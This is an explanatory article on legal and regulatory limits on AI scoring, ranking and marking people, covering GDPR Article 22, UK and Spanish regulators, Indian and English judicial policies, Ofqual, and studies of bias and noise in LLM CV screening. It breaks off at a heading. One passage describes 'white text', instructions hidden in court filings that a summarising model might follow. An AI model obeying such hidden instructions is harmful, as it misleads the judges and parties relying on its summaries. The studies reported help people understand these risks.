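# Restrictions on AI-made evaluations and decisions, and the role of explanation

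## What counts as an evaluation or decision made by AI?

Employers, lenders, universities and public offices use software to mark people's work, score applications and choose among applicants. Some laws and policies forbid using artificial intelligence (AI) for these tasks. Others allow it only if a person reviews the result or the people affected get an explanation.

An evaluation is a score, grade, ranking or written judgement of a person or their work, whether or not it has immediate consequences. A decision determines what the person gets, such as a job, a loan, a grant or a benefit. The restrictions in data protection law apply to decisions, but much of what AI systems produce is evaluation, and it can be hard to tell when an evaluation has become a decision.

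### One application in four steps

In a hypothetical case, Dana and 399 other people apply for a job as a payroll manager. A language model summarizes her CV in four sentences, then scores her fit for the job at 6 out of 10. The employer's software sorts all the applicants by score, which puts Dana in 57th place. The employer has time for 20 interviews, and that night the software emails a rejection to everyone below 20th place.

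The score and the ranking are evaluations. Whether the email is the decision depends on what happened just before it was sent. If a recruiter opened Dana's CV, weighed it against the others and could have moved her up, the recruiter decided and the ranking was advice. If nobody looked at the candidates below the cut-off, the outcome was fixed as soon as the cut-off was applied to the ranking, and the email only reported it.

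An employer might reply that a human made the decision by choosing the number 20. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, contrasts two businesses in its guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). One decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, and its system applies that rule, so a human made the decision. The other is a lettings platform whose system analyses a person's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, then allows or blocks the lease. Here the system makes the decision, because it makes a judgement about the person. Dana's case is closer to the lettings platform because, although a human set the cut-off, her place relative to it came from an assessment of her CV. The guidance is still a draft, on which the ICO took comments until 29 May.

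Employers often misjudge whether their decisions count as automated. The regulator ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025 for *Recruitment rewired*, its report on automated hiring. Most of those it spoke to thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them. According to ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?*, the regulator concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions. It had picked employers that seemed likely to use automated tools, so the proportion can't be generalized to all employers. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that employers misjudge their decisions by assuming a human was in charge when a recruiter "validates" an algorithm's ranking or never opens an applicant's video before the rejection goes out.

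Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has applied a similar test to a tool much like the one in Dana's case. A company planned to have AI analyse, score and rank CVs, and described the tool as support for a decision that a human would always make. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports that the authority issued a preventive warning, which is not a sanction. It told the company that the human must be able to assess the score critically and reach a conclusion not predetermined by the tool's output.

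### How a summary can settle the outcome

The summary can hurt a candidate's chances, even though it seems the most harmless of the four steps because it contains no number and rejects nobody. A recruiter with 400 CVs may read only the summaries, and then anything the model left out of Dana's summary cannot count in her favour. A summary can also contain an evaluation that is not obvious.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million CV summaries for *Bias in the Tails*. They built 1,073 synthetic CVs, paired them with real job postings and put each CV under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and gender, changing nothing else. The first three sentences of each summary had to report facts from the CV, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant's experience fitted the role. The factual sentences stayed largely stable across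 names. The fourth changed little on average but a lot in a minority of cases. In one example, for a chief executive's post, the model credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under one name and with "staff management", which implies having done it, under another.

The team then had two language models score the applicants for fit from 1 to 10. When one of these, GPT-4o-mini, scored whole CVs, the scores for the eight versions of an application differed by two points or more in 5.4% of cases. With only the fourth sentence of the summary, the share rose to 14.0%. With the full four-sentence summary it was 5.9%, so the factual sentences seem to keep the score steady most of the time. They did so less well in the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence varied most. In those cases, full summaries produced gaps of at least two points 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for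 whole CVs.

The experiment found something closer to fragility than to simple prejudice. Scores based on the fourth sentence alone did not consistently favour any group, although scores based on whole CVs did. Of the cases where changing the name caused a large shift, between 72% and 88% were also unstable when the same model processed the same name twice with different random seeds. This fragility is still a problem for Dana if a turn of phrase lowers her score by two points. An older experiment, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), also found some differences between summaries for different racial groups, though not considerable ones, and almost none by gender.

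Neither experiment included a human recruiter. The nearest evidence comes from online search. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 2,004 people, in which those who saw an AI summary above their search results reported views closer to the summary's stance than those who saw none. The effect could be weaker in hiring, because recruiters have training and can check the CV, or stronger if they are tired and opening the CV takes an extra click.

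Some definitions are broad enough to include these early steps. *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI* (Ezzell, 2025), a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts predictions and recommendations as automated decisions if no human is directly involved in producing them. In Australia, a disclosure duty that begins on 10 December 2026 covers programs that "make or inform" a decision with a significant effect on a person. *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026), by the law firm Holding Redlich, explains that the duty can cover a program that is a key factor in a human's decision, and gives candidate ranking tools as a likely case. Under that approach, Dana's ranking could count even if a recruiter made the final decision carefully.

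### Four kinds of system

The software in Dana's case could work in several ways.

- A fixed rule applies a condition that a person wrote in advance, such as "reject anyone without a payroll qualification".
- A predictive model trained for one task turns the facts of a case into a score or category, using patterns from past cases whose outcomes are known.
- A generative model, such as a large language model, writes its answer as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
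- A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text.

Decision models are the newest of the four. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the example of a parcel that arrived damaged, for which the model returns 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalating the case and 0.04 for asking for more information. Available products include Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI, according to *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026).

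They are attractive because other software can act on the number directly. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) studies what it calls a decision gate. The program compares the probability of the most likely option with a threshold. If the probability reaches the threshold, the program acts on that option; if not, it passes the case to a stronger model or to a person. Suppose Dana's employer set the threshold at 0.90. The program would send out a "reject" at 0.93 without any human review, but would pass one at 0.71 to a recruiter.

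A generative model can yield probabilities too, but less directly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If an option consists of the tokens w₁ to wₘ, its probability is the product of the probabilities of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(option) = p(w₁ | prompt) × p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × p(wₘ | prompt, w₁ … wₘ₋₁)

The probabilities a language model gives to the listed options add up to at most one, because the model also gives some probability to other text it could have written. A decision model divides all its probability among the listed options. Neither design guarantees that answers given a probability of 0.9 will be right nine times in ten, although the makers of decision models advertise this as an aim.

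The same network can act as a generative model when it summarises Dana's CV and as a decision model when it scores her. The method in *General Decision Models* (2026) takes an ordinary language model, labels the options with letters, ends the prompt where the answer's letter would come, and reads off the probability of each letter. With this method and no further training, Qwen3.8-27B, a language model whose weights are public, came within a few points of Jev. A rule that mentions only "generative AI" therefore leaves it unclear whether scoring is covered. Naming the task instead, as in "no AI scoring of applicants", avoids this problem.

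### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions differ in how much they leave the organisation free to do. The table runs from the strictest to the lightest.

| Restriction | What it requires | What it would mean for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Outright bar | No AI in the task, even if a human signs the result | The recruiter works from the CVs, with no AI summary, score or ranking |
| Sole-reliance rule | AI may contribute, but the decision may not rest on its output alone | A person who can overrule the ranking considers her case before the rejection goes out |
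| Right to opt out | The organisation may automate, unless the person refuses | She can ask for a human assessment instead |
| Right to human review | The organisation may automate, but a person must reconsider the decision on request | She gets the rejection first and can then ask someone to look again |
| Duty to explain | The organisation may automate, but must give an account of it | She learns how or why, and the rejection stands unless some other rule lets her challenge it |

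The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse because both put a human somewhere in the process. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes them by timing. Human involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision, and if it is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated. Human intervention comes afterwards, when the person affected asks for it. The difference matters because a right to opt out or to have a review doesn't help an applicant who doesn't know that software assessed her, or who gives up and applies elsewhere.

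### The basic rule of GDPR Article 22

Many later laws are modeled on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example. If nobody looked at Dana's application, her rejection is the kind of case the preamble describes. Courts have had to interpret "solely" to decide how much human involvement is enough to take a decision outside Article 22.

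The rule does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Even under these exceptions, the decision may not be based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it.

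In the table's terms, Article 22 is a sole-reliance rule, replaced within its exceptions by a right to human review. Lawyers disagree about whether the sole-reliance rule is a prohibition, which binds the employer from the start, or a right, which Dana would have to invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) describes the dispute. The Irish Data Protection Commission's advice to the public, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, combines the two readings. It first describes a right, then states that such processing is permitted "only" in the three excepted cases.

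The UK inherited the article but changed it from 5 February 2026. What the ICO calls a prohibition with exceptions became a right of challenge with safeguards, so an employer may automate most such decisions if the applicant can contest them. The article still applies in the EU, though the European Commission has proposed rewording it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links the article to an €825 million fine on Uber. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated hiring decisions for their joint enforcement action in 2027.

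### Kinds of explanation

Article 22 does not list reasons among its minimum safeguards. The UK's replacement requires organisations to give people information about the decisions they have taken, and the ICO says that repeating the privacy notice is not enough. A privacy notice describes how a system works in general. In Dana's case, it might state that the software compares CVs with the job description and ranks applicants by score, which is true for all 400 applicants. The reasons for her rejection would have to be specific to her, for instance that the model gave weight to a two-year gap in her employment. In the ICO's example of an automated loan decision, the person may need to know what data the lender processed, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified.

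Laws may require an explanation of how a system works in general, an explanation of a particular decision, or both. A Spanish decree in force since 5 October 2026 requires the general kind. Mondaq reports that employers that use algorithms to decide working conditions must explain the systems' criteria and operating rules to employees. An employee could know these and still not know why her own shift changed.

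It also matters where an explanation comes from. If the employer asks the language model why it gave Dana 6 out of 10, and the model cites her limited experience of managing staff, that answer is a self-explanation. An external explanation comes from a person or system other than the one that made the decision, such as a recruiter who examines the file and writes down reasons, or an analyst who removes the employment gap from the CV, runs the model again and reports that the score rose to 8. A decision model writes no text, so if it rejected Dana, any reasons she received would have to be external, even if a language model wrote them. A generative model can easily produce a self-explanation that reads well, but it generates this text one token at a time, like any other, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation identifies what affected the score.

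## Where is generative AI already barred from judging, and are the bars obeyed?

Judges, examiners and employers already work under outright bars and sole-reliance rules, and the rule-makers give different reasons for them.

| Rule | What AI may not do | Does human approval cure it? | Reason the rule-maker gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala High Court's policy for district courts (2025) | Help to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment | No | Responsibility for a judgment lies fully with the judge |
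| Guidance for judges in England and Wales (October 2025) | Nothing outright, but the guidance advises against using AI for legal research and legal analysis | Yes, if the judge checks the output and reads the documents | AI tools make errors, and public chatbots may disclose what judges type into them |
| Ofqual's rule on marking in England (since 2023) | Mark students' work alone | Yes, if a person's judgement goes into the mark | Marking requires human judgement, and AI marks may be biased, wrong or impossible to explain |
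| California's SB 947 on firing and discipline (2026) | Serve as the sole basis for firing or disciplining a worker | Yes, if a person oversees and verifies the decision | Automated systems make errors and show bias |
| EU ban on social scoring (2025) | Score people on their behaviour or characteristics in ways that lead to detrimental treatment | No | The risk is unacceptable whatever the safeguards |

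Where the table has a "yes", somebody has to do some checking, not just sign. The rules differ in how clearly they define how much checking is required.

### Two courts, one principle

The High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, issued its AI policy in July 2025 for district court judges and the staff who assist them, including interns and law clerks. According to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, the policy bars them from using AI to reach a finding or judgment "under any circumstances". The stated reason is that the judge is fully responsible for the content and integrity of an order. Jennath (2025), in *'AI Tools Not Be Used To Arrive At Judgments'*, adds that the court was worried about privacy, data security and the erosion of trust in judicial decisions. Gujarat's High Court has since issued its own policy, which TaxGuru describes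 as the second by an Indian high court.

The Kerala policy still allows courts to use AI for several tasks. They may use approved tools to schedule cases under human supervision, and to translate legal texts if a qualified translator or a judge verifies the result. They may also use case-law databases in which AI summarises the search results, as long as the judge carefully checks every citation.

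Judges in England and Wales have a much looser rule. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) also makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name, but says generative AI could be a useful "secondary tool" if they follow the guidelines. It lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task. Its "tasks not recommended" are legal research, because AI is a poor way to find new information that a judge can't verify, and legal analysis, because public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. Language models' output on the law also draws heavily on American and historic material.

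Suppose a judge has to decide whether a tenant received a notice to quit. In Kerala, she may not ask an AI tool whether the evidence shows that he did, even if she then reads all the evidence and reaches the same conclusion. In England, she may ask the tool to summarize the witness statements, but she must read them too. Asking it whether the tenant received the notice would go against advice there, but it isn't prohibited.

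The principle that judges are responsible for their judgments doesn't by itself imply an outright bar. A judge can take full responsibility for a conclusion someone else suggested, as judges do when they accept a barrister's argument. To derive a bar from this principle, the Kerala court would need a further premise, for instance that a judge who sees the machine's answer first will tend to adopt it without really deciding. That is a claim about human behaviour that evidence could support or undermine.

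The limits of an outright bar are also unclear. A Kerala judge may read an AI summary of a precedent, check that the case exists, and still reach a different judgment because the summary left out a distinction. Dana faced the same problem with the summary of her CV. The English guidance addresses this by requiring that judges "always read the underlying documents".

Reading the documents also protects a judge against "white text", a trick the guidance describes. White text is text that software can read but people can't see, such as white letters on a white background. A party could hide an instruction in a filing this way, and a model summarising the filing might follow it. The judge would be safe only if she formed her view from the visible evidence instead of the summary.

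English judges have described one use of AI that avoids most of these difficulties, because it happens after the decision has been made. Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court, said in an April 2026 speech that judges prepare their judgment in the normal way and then have an AI tool suggest how to anonymise it. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that the judge is free to ignore the suggestions.

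### Exam marking in England

Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England, wrote to all the awarding organisations it oversees in September 2023 to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. There are some 240 of these organisations, and they issue about 11 million certificates a year. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require human judgement in marking. It also gives a precautionary reason, which is that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how AI awards marks could make the system unfair.

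The requirement for human judgement is partly a matter of definition. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person" who marks work or reviews marking, so under that wording a model could not be an assessor, however accurate it became.

The rule does not cover computer-based marking if human experts set the marking scheme and the system cannot adapt beyond it, because Ofqual does not count this as AI. A program that gives one mark for "Paris" and none for anything else applies a judgement that an examiner has already made, like the payment-card rule in the ICO's example. A language model that marks an essay on the causes of the First World War has to make a new judgement about each answer.

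Ofqual kept its position in 2026 and explained it more fully. *Using AI in marking* (2026), an Ofqual post about its research, says AI is promising for training markers and checking their work but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. It notes that performance varies widely between contexts and that marking maths is very different from marking English, so evidence from one subject can't justify AI marking in general. When Ofqual updated its policy that July, it said its regulatory approach "remains the same", in a notice repeated in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

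Much of the 2026 argument is about appeals. A student who thinks a mark is wrong can now ask for a second human review. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January that AI was not ready for sole marking because it still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) also reports his view that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

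When a student appeals an examiner's mark of 14 out of 25 for an essay, a senior examiner can check whether the first one applied the marking criteria reasonably. If a model gave the mark, the senior examiner can still mark the essay again, but she can't easily tell whether the original mark came from a defensible reading of the criteria or from something irrelevant, such as the length of the answer. Her new mark might correct that student's result, but it wouldn't reveal whether thousands of other students had lost marks in the same way.

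### When is AI the "sole" marker?

Teachers in England mark some coursework themselves, and the rule on using AI for this is unclear. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the large exam boards, issues guidance to schools. Haileybury Turnford's summary of the JCQ rules, *JCQ updated AI rules and guidance May 2025* (2025), tells schools to make sure that teachers "do not rely solely" on AI tools for marking. That wording lets teachers use them for part of the marking.

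A public row about this permission followed in November 2026. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's, a London school that bans AI marking, called the guidance preposterous. He objected that teachers have had no training in marking with AI, that they may use any chatbot they like, and that no evidence shows general chatbots can mark fairly or accurately (Head Topics, *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*). He also pointed out that the education secretary, Lucy Powell, had told Parliament she did not believe AI had a place in marking. *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, reports another complaint: schools punish students who have AI write their coursework, and it's awkward for teachers to insist on that while using AI to mark it.

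JCQ replied that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking. Ofqual replied that it can't be the only marker, which is a weaker restriction. A teacher might paste 30 history essays into a chatbot, skim the suggested marks and change two of them. The chatbot wasn't the only marker, because she looked at every mark and changed some, but it was surely the primary one. She could argue that she complied with Ofqual's wording, but probably not with JCQ's.

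The same gap could exist under other rules against sole reliance. California's SB 947 forbids employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), employers that use such a system for assistance must have a person oversee and verify the decision, and must tell the worker they used it. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who introduced the bill, argued that these systems are prone to "errors, bias, and misjudgments", and his office pointed to workers fired by mistake. Texas's SB 1188 similarly requires practitioners to keep human oversight of AI-generated medical decisions and to tell patients about the AI, according to the National Law Review's summary.

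A lawsuit against Meta suggests what a borderline case might look like. Current and former employees allege that the company used AI systems, keystroke monitoring and "algorithmically assisted performance ranking" to choose people for layoffs, and that this disadvantaged workers on maternity or disability leave. These allegations are unproven. If a manager had approved a layoff list made this way, the outcome under a rule like California's would depend on whether the manager verified each case or only the list as a whole.

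### Would anyone notice a breach?

It is hard to know how often people break these rules, because much of the conduct they cover is private. A judge or teacher can consult a chatbot on a phone and leave no trace in the judgment or the mark.

Kerala's policy goes further than the English guidance by requiring courts to log every use of AI, including the tool and the steps a human took to verify its output. Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) reports that violations carry penalties. The log works well for permitted uses, such as a translation that somebody later questions, but it's much weaker against forbidden ones because it relies on the person who broke the rule to record it.

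In England the public has even less information about whether judges use AI. Judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a losing party may never learn that the judge used an AI-written summary. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary gives judges a list of signs that a party's submissions may be AI-written, including unfamiliar citations, American spelling and a prompt left in the text. Readers could detect careless use by looking for the same signs in a judgment, but they would find few if the judge had checked the citations and rewritten the prose.

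California's duty to tell workers helps more, because it informs someone with a reason to complain. A worker who learns that software contributed to her dismissal can ask the labor commissioner, the attorney general or a local prosecutor to look into it. But an employer willing to let software make the decision may also fail to mention the software. This could affect many workers. ITPro cites an OECD survey in which 90% of the American managers polled had at least one algorithmic management tool in their workplace.

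### Which reasons would outlast better models?

Confidentiality is the reason for restricting AI that technology could most easily address. English judges must treat whatever they type into a public chatbot as published to all the world, and Kerala's judges must avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek unless the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved them. If a court ran a model on its own machines and kept the data there, most of this concern would go away, but a litigant could still object to a machine weighing her evidence.

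Errors and bias are also temporary reasons for restricting AI. Ofqual treats its caution about them as provisional and asks for evidence about particular subjects and uses. If a model marked GCSE maths as accurately as trained examiners, and equally well for different groups of students, this objection would no longer apply to GCSE maths, but it would still apply to English essays until someone had tested the model on them.

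Ofqual objects that explanations for AI marks may be unreliable, unavailable or hard to interpret. Better marking may not resolve this lack of transparency, because a model could become more accurate without becoming any easier to question.

Better AI performance alone would not meet the demand for human judgement. Ofqual could change its definition of an assessor, and has said that it may amend its rules, but that would be a decision about who ought to mark exams. Its 2026 post describes high-stakes qualifications as a "social contract" in which students expect trained human examiners to mark their work. A generation that grew up with reliable AI marking might not share that expectation, and the argument for human marking would then be much weaker.

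Someone must answer for a judgment whether the tool behind it is right 70% or 99.9% of the time, so responsibility remains a reason to restrict AI even as models improve. But it doesn't determine how strict a rule should be, because a rule-maker can hold people responsible and still let them use AI, as the English guidance does.

The EU's ban on social scoring has yet another basis. The National Law Review interprets it, along with the EU's other prohibited practices, as a defence of human autonomy against manipulation and comprehensive surveillance. On that view, a system that scored people's behaviour more accurately would be no more acceptable, and might well be worse because it would be better at surveillance.

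## Can generative models judge people reliably?

Some of these restrictions assume that AI makes errors and treats some people unfairly, and tests could show whether it does. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, doubts that general-purpose models can pass such tests, or even be tested this way. He argued this in *Consequential decision making and general-purpose AI*, a presentation to Colorado's Joint Technology Committee on 16 December 2025.

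### Target, inputs and repeatability

The older system he uses as an example predicts how likely a child is to be in foster care two years after the first report to the authorities. Developers build such a system for one prediction, usually with data collected for that purpose. This gives it a known target, because after two years anyone with the records can count how many of the children were in foster care. It also has known inputs, such as how many mental health check-ins a parent has had in the past year. A second tester can repeat the first one's evaluation and get the same result.

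He says in his slides that the older systems have "many problems", but an agency could find the problems, then fix them or decide not to use the system.

According to the slides, general-purpose models "cannot be evaluated" in any of these ways. Their makers train them to converse and to be useful for almost anything, so no single outcome counts as the right one. They accept any text as input, and they may answer the same question differently the next time. Inspecting their parameters doesn't help much either. COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to predict reoffending, had 137 parameters, and a judge could understand one that recorded a defendant's zip code. GPT-3 had 175 billion, which nobody can usefully interpret one by one.

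His recommendation is milder than "cannot be evaluated" suggests. He would allow general-purpose AI in consequential decisions if someone can evaluate it reliably and reproducibly for the specific task, with a clear understanding of the scope of its inputs. He also wants accountability measures, such as explanations and recourse. Outside such decisions, he accepts it where the stakes are low, where people can check the output independently, as with code, or where a broader accountability framework exists, as in drug discovery. The last slide adds the caveat "Research is ongoing".

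These conditions would be pointless if no general-purpose model could ever meet them. His argument is more defensible if it means that nobody should assume a model meets them until someone has tested it on the task in question. He gives summarising documents as an example of a low-stakes use, but the summary of Dana's CV showed that it isn't low-stakes in hiring.

The missing target is partly a problem with hiring itself, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job. A purpose-built hiring model therefore has the same gap. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by constructing pairs of CVs in which one was known to be better qualified. They started from a real job advert and generated a CV that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made a weaker version by removing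 some of these, or a stronger one by adding qualifications the advert listed as preferred. Any competent screener should pick the better CV. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

So a general-purpose model can be evaluated on a specific task. But these pairs of CVs are easy to compare, because one candidate has all the other's qualifications and more, while real applicants usually have different strengths. Models did worse when the two CVs were more alike. They also often failed to declare a tie between candidates with identical qualifications, which means something irrelevant influenced the choice.

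### Seven runs on the same CVs

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give the same CV the same score each time. They had four models score each of 572 CVs from 11 occupations against a job description seven times, with nothing changed between runs. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are generative models from OpenAI, and Jev and Laya, which are decision models. Each model answered the same questions, such as what share of the required skills the CV showed, and a formula turned the answers into a score out of 100.

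Each occupation had between 41 and 65 CVs. The researchers averaged each CV's seven scores and took the five CVs with the highest averages as the reference shortlist. Then they counted how many of those five were missing from the top five in each run.

| Model | Type | Reference top five missing from a run | Places on a five-person shortlist | Typical variation in a CV's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
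| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 29.6% | 1.5 | 4.11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Generative | 18.3% | 0.9 | 1.43 |
| Jev | Decision | 2.9% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Laya | Decision | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The number of places is five times the percentage. If a recruiter ran GPT-6.1 Sol once, the shortlist would typically leave out about one of the five people with the best average scores. GPT-6 Luna would leave out three in total over two runs, and Jev would leave out one in about seven runs. Two single runs would probably differ from each other more than a single run differs from the average, because an average of seven runs is steadier than any one run.

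Some of the difference between the models comes from the scoring formula. The question about required skills has five levels and a weight of 30 points, so adjacent levels are 7.5 points apart when all the questions count. A generative model has to choose one level, so its score changes by 7.5 points if it switches between "about half" and "most" of the skills. A decision model gives each level a probability, and the formula takes the weighted average. If its probability for "most" falls from 0.55 to 0.45, with the rest on "about half", the score drops by 0.75 points. The generative models' coarser scale also produces more ties for fifth place, which the researchers say explains part of the disagreement.

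The rest is randomness in the models. An employer could reduce it by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. But OpenAI's interface lets users change the temperature only when the models' reasoning is switched off, and switching it off might make their judgements worse. The employer could also run the model several times and average the scores, but this costs more and takes longer.

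Laya gave identical scores in every run, but its scores were nearly useless for telling suitable CVs from unsuitable ones in a second experiment, which used 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions already labelled as a fit or not. The chance that it scored a suitable CV higher than an unsuitable one was 0.520, compared with 0.5 for guesswork. The other three models were better than chance but not by much, at 0.647 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.636 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.632 for Jev. These results are far below Claude Sonnet 4's 96% on constructed pairs, probably because messy CVs are harder to compare. The labels may also contain mistakes, and they record a judgement of fit, not how well anyone did in the job.

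### How noise hides bias

The same team tested for bias with counterfactual CVs, changing one thing that shouldn't matter and scoring the CV again, much as Nghiem and colleagues did with names. They added a single line at the top, either a statement such as "Gender: Female" or a name that suggests a gender, ethnicity or origin, and left the rest of the CV and all the other candidates' scores unchanged. If two versions that differ only in this line get different scores, the line caused the difference, unless the score would have changed anyway.

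That exception matters a lot for a noisy model. GPT-6 Luna gave CVs marked female 0.33 points more on average than the same CVs marked male, and Jev gave them 0.12 points more. Only Jev's smaller gap was statistically significant, and a rough calculation shows why. Luna's score for the same CV varies by about 4.1 points between runs, so the difference between two scores varies by about 5.8 (4.1 × √2). Averaging over 572 CVs reduces the uncertainty to 5.8 ÷ √572, or about 0.24 points. Luna's gap of 0.33 is less than one and a half times that, so it could easily be chance. The same calculation for Jev gives an uncertainty of 0.03, and its gap is four times that.

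So either GPT-6 model could be biased even though the audit found no significant bias in it. Luna could have a larger bias than Jev and still pass. An auditor could reduce the noise by scoring every CV many times, but would need about 68 runs of Luna to match the precision of one run of Jev, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of the noise.

Noise can also produce false alarms about discrimination. Luna's shortlists changed by 29.6% even when nobody altered anything. When the researchers added "Ethnicity: Asian" to CVs in Luna's top five, half of those CVs fell off the shortlist, but adding "Ethnicity: White" also pushed out 38.9%. A campaigner or journalist who tried one CV under two names could easily report a bias that the next run would reverse.

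The biases in Jev were small. The largest average gap was 0.37 points, in favour of CVs that gave the applicant's origin as Africa over those that gave North America. In some cases, names mattered more than stated ethnicity. Asian names lowered scores by 0.11 points relative to White names, while stating Asian ethnicity made almost no difference. The study covered only English CVs, used two names for most groups, and did not look at disability or age.

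### Which applicants gain and lose?

Researchers first used counterfactual CVs to test human employers. In the early 2000s, economists answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs and found that those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a later version of this experiment, which had found a gap of 1.6 percentage points at 108 large American companies. They asked 14 language models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name.

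Only pairs with different answers can reveal bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 pairs, choosing the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. That is a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of all pairs, in favour of White names. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender.

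Here too, averages can hide many cases in which the name changed the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the gap of 3.01 points, answered differently for 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out. Among the newer models, the lowest count was 547. Ordinary randomness can't explain the differences, since the researchers had set the temperature to zero. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name is still harmed if someone from another group loses one for the same reason.

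The broadest of these studies, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), gave each of 29 models 70,800 choices between two candidates, across 177 American occupations. The CVs stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Among the 20 models that had been through alignment training, which adapts a model to human instructions and norms, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, an advantage comparable to that of an extra year of education. Black candidates had an 8% advantage over White ones, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be chosen than others.

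The researchers compared models before and after this training and found that it caused much of the pattern. It made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. One possible reason is that alignment data rarely includes defenses of disabled people. In the only model family whose training data the team could inspect, safety examples arguing for a group's equality covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. Employers can't solve the problem by using the models from before this training, because qualifications had almost no effect on those models' output.

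A study from Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern after removing names from CVs and varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models tested could identify an applicant's ethnicity almost perfectly from these details. Across 18 models, CVs with details typical of Chinese men did best overall, and those of Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank lowest. When the models scored CVs one at a time, the men's versions ranked above the women's in all four ethnic groups. Asking for a short rationale before the score didn't reliably help, and the rationale may not mention the detail that affected the score.

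It isn't clear why women do better in one study and worse in another. Perhaps alignment training changed how models respond to the word "female" but not how they respond to a hobby like baking pastries. It may also matter whether models choose between two people or score them separately. An audit that tests only names or labels could miss bias triggered by hobbies, and an audit in the United States is weak evidence about bias in Singapore. Many employers remove names from CVs to be fair, but this may not prevent discrimination.

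### Models that favour AI-written CVs

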